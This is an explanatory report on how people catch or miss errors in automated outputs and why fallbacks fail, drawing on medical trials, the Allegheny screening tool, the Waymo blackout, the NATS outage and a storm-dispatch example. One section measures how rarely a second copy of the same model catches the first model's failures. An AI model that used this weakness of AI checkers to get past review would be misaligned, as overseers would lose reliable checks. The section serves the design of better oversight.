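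## When do people accept a wrong output, and when do they catch it?

The decision record for the storm shows that M. Shah approved 400 homes in 50 seconds without opening a single record. This looks like automation bias, which is undue trust in an automated output. However, accepting a wrong output may be reasonable if the ranking was right in every earlier storm and the dispatcher has nothing to compare it with.

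*Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses a distinction from automation research between errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A dispatcher makes an error of commission by sending a crew to an empty house because it is first in the ranking, and an error of omission by overlooking a patient because the list leaves out that patient's home. The dispatcher has to doubt something on the screen to catch the first error and look beyond it to catch the second.

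People also reject advice they should accept. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

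Overriding a tool more often therefore does not in itself improve decisions. Reviewers help only if they accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. They seem to do this to some extent. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites studies in which people agreed with correct recommendations more often than with incorrect ones.

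### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors with AI training still follow a language model's mistakes. The 44 doctors recruited in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training on what these models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references.

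Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of them.

Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% in the group given only error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6). Only half of the second group's cases contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other half, the reasoning score was about 28 points lower on the flawed cases, twice the average difference.

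The trial is small, but its result is too large to attribute to chance. Its implications for a clinic are less clear, because a tool there is probably wrong less often than in three cases out of six. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in both groups had taken it.

Qazi and colleagues compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so their trial cannot separate automation bias from the harm of bad advice in general. Wrong advice from a colleague might have lowered the scores as well. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from an AI for one group and from a colleague for the other, and giving a third group no advice. Any extra errors under the AI label would be due to automation bias, and the third group would show how many mistakes doctors make unaided.

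Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether doctors respond differently to advice when they think it comes from an AI. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other doctors much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they were told an AI had written it, but they were no less likely to be misled by it. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice.

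This supports the objection, though not conclusively. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice and took place before doctors had chatbots that write fluent explanations. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none. Other research has produced mixed results. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate.

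Whether the doctor's mistake counts as automation bias makes little difference to patients, but it matters for the remedy, because a warning specifically about AI can remove only the part of the effect that comes from the AI label. A faulty model can also mislead more people than the few who ask a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong advice to everyone who uses it.

Experience makes people less likely to accept a wrong output, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced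 readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops were much larger than in the trial with 44 doctors, perhaps because a suggested category on a scale is easier to adopt without thinking than a written diagnosis.

### Sixty patients with wrong labels

Doctors in a clinic usually learn what happens to at least some of their patients, which ought to expose a bad tool in time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 doctors, 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second. (A different study, also with 223 participants, is easy to confuse with this one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites it for the finding that wrong AI advice pushed health professionals' accuracy below what they achieved without any.)

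Each doctor saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery, with or without the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

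| Experiment and label | Share of patients the doctors treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors believed the labels and also believed that a drug with no effect worked, perhaps partly because trusting the labels affected what they saw. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. But the same doctor treated about 27 patients with that label and 17 with the other, and could have noticed that both groups recovered equally often.

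The experiments had no group that received the same labels from a human expert, so they can't show whether the doctors would have trusted a colleague's wrong labels just as much. Vinas and colleagues also caution that the task was artificial. Participants had little to go on except the label and the outcomes, with no patient histories and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI. They also reported their own profession on a survey platform.

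### The screeners in Allegheny County

Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information to work with and did better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used records from several public services to predict bad outcomes for a child and showed a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that the county would remove the child from home, it marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, which a screener could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

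The county later discovered that some of the database queries behind the score had been wrongly returning zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study real decisions made with wrong scores, which would have been unethical to set up deliberately. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen.

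The screeners investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory before the tool arrived and 71% of those that qualified afterwards, so they had not ignored it. But they followed wrong scores less often, investigating 66% of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked wrongly.

Screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case or offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others, so the screeners' doubts were mostly well founded. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except among the very highest.

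Hearing the caller and reading the county's records directly both helped the screeners catch wrong scores. The fault was in the calculation, so the records still showed the correct history. If a record had been out of date, the screener and the tool would have shared the error, and only the call could have revealed it. A dispatcher who checks the ranking against the health authority's list likewise shares any error in that list with the tool, and some of the staff who relied on Maven for the Minab target were probably in the same position.

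De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned to assess calls before scores were introduced, so the result may not hold for people who have always worked with a score or whose skills have faded. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have helped screeners notice the zeros, or it might have led them to stop reading the records.

The study does not quite show that anyone detected an error. A screener who hears an alarming call and sends an investigator can make a good decision without asking whether the score is right. This may be encouraging for the design of a review, because it suggests that reviewers with good evidence of their own do not need to understand how the model fails. But many of the errors were small, and the comparison is with a recalculated prediction, not with what happened to each child. Some of the children behind the 57% figure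 may have needed an investigation anyway, so it is not a count of mistakes.

Later field experiments tested whether such scores help. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave or withheld algorithm support for 4,681 decisions about child-protection investigations. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital visits related to maltreatment, and child injuries fell by 29%. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo followed 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score beside the standard case records directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and their cases had fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both experiments show that people with a score and other evidence can do better than people without the score. Neither experiment planted wrong scores, so they don't show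 how many errors people catch.

### Eighteen seconds per home

Even a conscientious dispatcher could not review 400 homes properly in an afternoon. If Shah had taken two hours instead of 50 seconds, that would have allowed 18 seconds per home. A real check involves opening the record, finding the date when someone last confirmed the address, and ringing the household. If that takes four minutes, Shah could check 30 homes in two hours. Checking all 400 would take one dispatcher almost 27 hours, so finishing in two hours would require 14 dispatchers.

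| Reviewer | Items | Total time | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in the 2025 trial | 6 cases | 75 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Doctor answering patients' messages | 150 messages | 90 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Dispatcher with two hours | 400 homes | 120 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Shah, according to the record | 400 homes | 50 seconds | 0.125 seconds |

The figures for messages come from *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, which describes a typical day in American primary care. Many messages need only a glance, so a low average time per message does not prove that doctors are careless. Still, doctors who review AI-drafted replies seem to miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors and about the same share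 of planted omissions.

Shah has time for 30 checks. If 20 of the 400 placements are wrong, a random 30 will include one or two of them. It would be better to ring the homes on the medical list, starting with those whose addresses have gone longest without being confirmed. A patient who has moved but kept the same mobile number could then give the new address, though a patient who was never on the list would still get no call.

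Time pressure can make the errors people accept from an AI larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct judgment for a wrong one. These errors were no more frequent under the time limit, but they were larger, because the experts gave more weight to the AI when they had to hurry.

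People can miss rare errors even without a deadline. AHRQ warns that clinicians may grow less watchful when a system rarely makes mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong such an effect can be in a task without AI advice. Students who had to identify cancerous white blood cells in images missed 51% of them when only 10% of the cells were cancerous.

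Adding more students did not help. A majority vote among seven students did worse than one student alone, because when each voter misses more than half of the targets, the majority misses even more. If reviewers of AI outputs behave similarly, experiments in which a quarter or half of the advice is wrong overestimate the share of errors people would catch in ordinary use.

Reviewers who look for errors also object to some correct outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgments. If dispatchers disagreed at the same rates, and 20 of the 400 placements in the ranking were wrong, they would object to about 9 wrong placements and 38 right ones. If every objection led to a reversal, the number of wrong placements would rise from 20 to about 49.

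At those rates, reversing every placement that a dispatcher objects to reduces the number of errors only if more than 18.5% of placements were wrong to begin with. If overlooking a patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 2.5%, so review is worthwhile even for a fairly accurate ranking. It helps to ring the household after an objection instead of moving it down the list, because a false alarm then takes only a four-minute phone call.

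### Changes with measured effects

A warning and a confidence cue improved doctors' reasoning in a second trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

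The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The light is itself an automated output, and doctors may have trusted it instead of checking the case. Trusting the light works when the three models detect the error, as they may when a researcher has planted it. It would not help, and could make things worse, if all the models made the same mistake and the light was green. The result supports such cues where the second opinion is reasonably independent, but the interval is wide enough that the benefit could be small.

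Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Shah could pick the ten most urgent homes from the medical list, then compare them with the ranking. Doing this for all 400 would take too long, so the method suits decisions when there are only a few cases or a sample is enough.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A dispatcher can verify an explanation such as "High priority because of a breathing machine at 12 Mill Lane, last confirmed 13 months ago" with one phone call, but probably can't do the same with a list of weights from the model.

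Whether people correct a wrong output also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If the dispatch software lets Shah approve 400 homes with one click but requires a written reason to move one, it encourages approval. Making the two equally easy would cost the power company very little.

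Test cases with known answers can make reviewers more alert to rare errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told users how they had done on those. When cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the known images, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When they appeared in half of the known images, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

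A larger gain came from asking for probabilities instead of yes or no, and then correcting them. With the known images at 20%, majority votes among nine users missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues also averaged nine probabilities and adjusted the result with the formula

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β,

where p is the original probability, f is the corrected one, and the known images determine α and β. If α and β are both 1, for example, 35% becomes 59%, and the cell changes from "probably healthy" to "probably cancerous". Applying the correction only to each user separately made the misses worse, at around 60%. Applying it to the group's average as well cut them to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

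The power company could copy part of this by putting a few homes whose addresses it knows are wrong into its practice rankings and telling dispatchers which ones they missed. It should keep these homes out of the live ranking, where a wrong address could send a crew to the wrong street. We don't know whether the gains would carry over from cell images to addresses.

None of these experiments gave reviewers facts that the model lacked, although having such facts was probably the Allegheny screeners' main advantage. The power company could test in a drill whether they help. Half of the dispatchers would see only the ranking, while the other half would also see when someone last confirmed each address and have time to ring 30 households. The company could then count how many of the planted errors each half caught and how many correct placements each half changed.

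## Why is the fallback missing when it is needed?

A dispatcher who notices that the ranking is wrong needs another way to decide which homes come first. In the storm case, the fallback is a telephone line, which probably seems adequate on ordinary days because hardly anyone calls it. It can fail if too many people call during the storm, the storm cuts the line, staff no longer know how to rank homes without the model, or an outside supplier ends a service the line depends on.

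### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which ran about 1,000 driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in unclear situations a car could send a remote operator a request to confirm its choice. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, the operator can tell the car the safest thing to do but doesn't take control of it.

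Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests. A backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops, since the fleet had about 1,000 cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding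 to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency crews could call a Waymo hotline, but the surge slowed that too.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure". In his view, Waymo could not help so many cars at once, though their software had not failed. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, which it did only that evening. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said Waymo should have foreseen the problem because California loses power all the time.

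Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether it had too few operators or managed the requests badly.

Even a short surge can cause long delays. Suppose a company with a much larger fleet has 40 operators who each handle two requests a minute, or 80 in total. On a normal day, 60 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. In a blackout, 120 arrive each minute and the queue grows by 40 a minute.

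| Minutes into the surge | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 400 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 2,400 | 30 minutes |

If the surge ends after 30 minutes and requests fall back to 60 a minute, the operators reduce the queue by only 20 a minute and need another hour to clear it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some stalled Waymo cars were blocking others. If blocked cars add another 40 requests a minute, the queue in the example grows twice as fast.

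Hiring 20 more operators would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it. Suppose the company tells most cars to park, which cuts new requests to 20 a minute. The operators would then clear the queue in just over three minutes if the company acted five minutes into the surge, but they would need 20 minutes if it waited half an hour. This difference supports Koopman's argument for an earlier suspension, provided the cars can find somewhere to park.

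Waymo says it now sorts problems by urgency. This should get a car out of an ambulance's way sooner, but it doesn't increase the number of requests operators can handle. Waymo can also alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars don't need to request confirmation at dark traffic lights. This prevents much of the surge in requests, but it also removes a human check that Waymo once considered worthwhile. The 7,000 crossings don't show how safe the cars are without that check, because Waymo has not said how many of them an operator had confirmed.

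### When one event stops both systems

The blackout may also have cut some cars off from the operators. Axios reported that it knocked out mobile networks, and several experts at first suspected that lost connections explained the stalled cars. Waymo, which knows most about what happened, blamed the surge. But both explanations could be true, and Waymo's published account does not mention connections. As Smith points out, a complete loss of wireless communication would have left every car without remote help. The blackout would then have disabled both the traffic lights and the fallback for dealing with dark ones.

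A common-cause failure of this kind can make a backup much less useful than you would expect from its own reliability. If a main system and its backup are each down 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose a tenth of the main system's failures also disable the backup. These shared failures take up 0.1% of the time. The main system fails on its own for another 0.9% of the time, and the backup happens to be down for a hundredth of that, which adds 0.009%. The total is about 0.11%, or nine and a half hours a year. If p is the main system's failure rate, q is the chance that the backup fails for its own reasons, and β is the share of main failures that disable both, the two are down together for

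βp + (1 − β)pq

of the time.

Making the backup more reliable barely changes how often both systems are down together. If the backup's own failures fell from 1% to 0.1%, both would still be down 0.10% of the time. Halving the share of failures that disable both would cut that to 0.06%. It therefore makes sense to look for what the two systems have in common before paying for a more reliable backup.

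On 28 August 2023, UK air traffic control lost both its flight-plan system and the backup, neither of which used a learned model. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the regulator appointed, traces the failure to a single flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan met international standards. A European system added waypoints (named points along a route) to it and sent it to NATS, the company that manages air traffic over the UK.

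NATS's software then searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the plan the airline had filed. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The filed plan included DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software matched the two, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it.

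The primary system then disconnected from the controllers' system, as its designers intended, to avoid sending bad data. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected for the same reason. NATS lost both within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan.

The main and backup flight-plan systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on identical hardware. NATS and the software's maker, Frequentis Comsoft, said the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures. They knew of no other air traffic provider that used different software for its backup, and NATS said that developing, integrating and checking different software was expensive.

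The panel thought the system should at least have been able to set aside a plan that caused such an error. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so it was safest to stop and alert an engineer. This is a reasonable defence of the first shutdown but a weaker one of the second, since identical software given the same plan was bound to produce the same result. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented this.

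NATS also had a manual fallback, but it was far too slow. Staff could type in about 60 flight plans an hour, while the automatic system typically handled 800 in a busy hour. NATS had to limit departures and could not keep most flights on schedule, but nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

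NATS calculated that typing in 80% of the normal volume would take about 200 extra staff and cost £10.75 million a year. One failure of this size every seven to nine years would cost about the same per year, so the expense is not clearly unreasonable. But NATS expected so much typing to cause dangerous errors, and the panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified such a large manual fallback.

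### A second copy of the same model

Organisations that use one AI model to check another can have the same problem as NATS. Suppose the firm in the storm example uses one copy of a language model to read clinic notes and another to check the results. If the first copy misreads a note about a breathing machine, the second may well misread it too.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together. They ran 18,000 retail and financial tasks in which one agent passed its work to another. A fixed program, rather than another model, checked whether each agent had followed the rules. In a third of the tasks, both agents used the same model, Mistral Small. In the rest, the second agent used either a smaller model from the same vendor or a model from a different vendor.

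When two agents ran copies of the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%. Both actually failed on 36.3%, which is 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed.

| Second agent | Both failed, as a share of missions where either failed | Odds ratio | Second succeeded after the first failed |
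|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 784 | 8.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 73.6% | about 131 | 2.8% |
| Different model and vendor | 79.4% | about 107 | 12.7% |

The odds ratio compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded. A value of 1 would mean the failures were unrelated. Changing the model greatly reduced the ratio, but the failures remained strongly linked. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent further difference. The rise from 73.6% to 79.4% is misleading because the smaller model from the same vendor failed more often on its own, which reduced the share of failures the two agents had in common.

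The last column of the table is probably the most useful for choosing a checker. If the two copies had failed independently, the second would have succeeded on about 63% of the missions that the first got wrong, but it succeeded on only 8%. The smaller model succeeded on even fewer, so a checker needs to be good at the task as well as different from the model it checks.

Part of the overlap in failures may come from the handoff, since the second agent had to work with whatever the first gave it. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues had copies work without seeing each other's output, both still failed on about 83% of the missions where at least one failed.

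The experiment also tried only one replacement model from each vendor, so it can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker or stronger one. It measured whether agents failed on the same tasks, not whether a model told to look for mistakes would find them, and checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The 8% is a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of two copies as if they were independent, but it is not an estimate of how many errors an AI reviewer catches.

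Improving the first model may help more than adding a checker. When Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, did the first step, it failed on 1.7% of missions. The second agent's failure rate fell from about 37% to 5.9%, presumably because it had better work to build on.

### Whether people can still do the work

A manual fallback also depends on people who can do the work without the machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four centres in Poland, where doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The date then determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

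The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the tool made doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have spent less time on each one, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

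The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also a lower rate than before the tool was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If doctors had only lost the ability to work unaided, we would expect the tool to make up for it. A change in the patients or the workload could have lowered both rates. However, the drop in examinations without AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, so lost skill is still a plausible explanation.

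The closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of a similar tool, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate.

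This result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI also held up, but doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the research inconsistent.

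The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its tool for good, but it would be less reassuring during an outage, which resembles the Polish study more closely because people have to work unaided while they are still used to having help.

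Organisations can also lose skills when the people who have them leave. The Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm team at Central Command before the strike on Minab. At NATS, the panel expected that the last staff who knew how to maintain the old flight-plan system would in effect have retired by 2030. The system's replacement is due the same year, after long delays.

Hiring people only to wait for emergencies may not solve this. NATS told the panel that its specialist engineers stay expert by working on projects, and that extra staff hired for round-the-clock cover would not have that work. In the storm case, the power company could instead have every dispatcher rank some homes by hand each month before looking at the model's ranking.

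### When the supplier withdraws the service

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a financial technology company. Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* reports that employees suddenly lost access to Anthropic's model Claude and to the integrations and past conversations they used at work. Anthropic said by email that its automated systems had detected signs of policy violations and its staff had reviewed them, but it did not say which rule Belo had broken.

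Anthropic restored the accounts after more than 15 hours. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, called the suspension a false positive and partly credited his posts on X for the reversal. Most of the public information about the incident comes from Molina, but he also published Anthropic's email.

Belo already had a second supplier, Google's Gemini. Molina said that this helped the company keep working, but that switching meant losing its conversation history. A fallback therefore requires both a second supplier and the organisation's own copy of whatever the work depends on, such as prompts, documents and past results, in a form that the other model can use.

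A government can also force a supplier to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate those users from the others in time, so it shut off both models for everyone. For a company outside the United States, a second American supplier might be a poor fallback in such a case, because a similar order could apply to both suppliers.

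Some users depend on a supplier they have no contract with. In September 2026 Kitson reported, in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*, that OpenAI had decided to stop supplying Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had recently bought. OpenAI said it had no confidence that SpaceX would comply with the service agreements. A programmer who uses OpenAI's models through Cursor has no part in that dispute and may not be able to do anything about it. (What contracts promise about availability is a separate question.)

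If the firm in the storm example lost its usual model, it could send the same data to another model within minutes. But the power company approved its threshold of 80 only for version 4 of the old model, so the fallback has to include a threshold tested with the second model. A simpler method, such as ranking homes by medical need from a recent printed list, avoids this problem and doesn't depend on an AI supplier. It would be less precise, and it wouldn't correct any outdated addresses on the list.

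### How to test a fallback

Reading a plan aloud in a meeting will not reveal most of these problems. The review of the UK failure describes several that a realistic exercise could have exposed. NATS had data-entry terminals at its Prestwick centre, but the staff there were not trained to enter full flight plans. The engineer who could restart the system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. The conference call for airlines and airports could not handle everyone who needed it, and the panel said robust testing should have shown this beforehand.

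The staff also took too long to ask for help. They followed the escalation procedure and did not contact Frequentis Comsoft until more than four hours after the failure began. Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. No single person was in charge of the incident. A report on the NATS failure of December 2014 had already described a significant lack of planning for major incidents.

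The panel recommended that airlines, airports and air traffic control rehearse together regularly, because systems and staff change. Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Smith and a fellow legal scholar, Matthew Wansley, had called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed operators and overwhelmed retrieval crews. A useful drill would include all of these problems at once, since an earthquake might cause them together.

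For the storm case, a real test would start by taking the ranking away from the dispatchers during an ordinary shift, without telling them when. The firm could keep the model running in the background, visible to a supervisor, so that no patient is put at risk. The organisers should also cut any services a storm would cut, including the mobile network and the normal telephone line. If the backup is another computer system, it should receive the same faulty input that stopped the main system, because only unplugging the main machine would not have revealed the weakness at NATS.

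The test load has to be realistic too. If two people answer the telephone line and each call takes four minutes, they can handle 30 calls an hour. A test with ten callers would go well, but if all 400 households without power rang at once, the last would wait more than 13 hours. The power company could calculate this wait, but a drill would also show whether callers give up, ring again or call the ambulance service instead.

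Someone also has to decide when to switch to the fallback, and the drill should test that decision. The power company could set a rule in advance, for example that the duty manager switches if no valid ranking arrives within ten minutes. The drill can measure how long the switch takes, how many homes the dispatchers rank in an hour, and how many of those rankings are wrong. It should continue until a crew reaches the right door, because a correct list is no use if nobody can send it to the crews.

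A few successful drills cannot establish that a fallback is reliable. A fallback that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing five drills in a row. The power company would need 29 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. Few organisations can run that many full exercises, so drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none. Each fault found needs an owner, a repair date and another drill to check that the repair works.

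Organisations also need to practise the return to normal. NATS stopped issuing updates once it had lifted the flight restrictions, although airlines and airports were still dealing with the disruption. Some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. In the storm case, dispatchers may have spent the night writing down new addresses from telephone calls. Unless someone enters those addresses in the health authority's list, the model will use the old ones again in the next storm.

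## Who is responsible when each contract covers only its own part?

The addresses that dispatchers collect by telephone during the storm should go into the health authority's list, but no contract in the example requires anyone to add them. Each contract covers one organisation's part of the decision. Suppose the terms are roughly those suppliers commonly offer.

| Party | What it promises | What it does not promise |
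|---|---|---|
| Health authority | A list every 30 days | That the addresses are still right |
| Firm | A ranking of whatever list it receives | That the list is right, or that the ranking suits a given storm |
| Cloud provider | Working computers for 99.9% of each month | That the ranking they return is correct |
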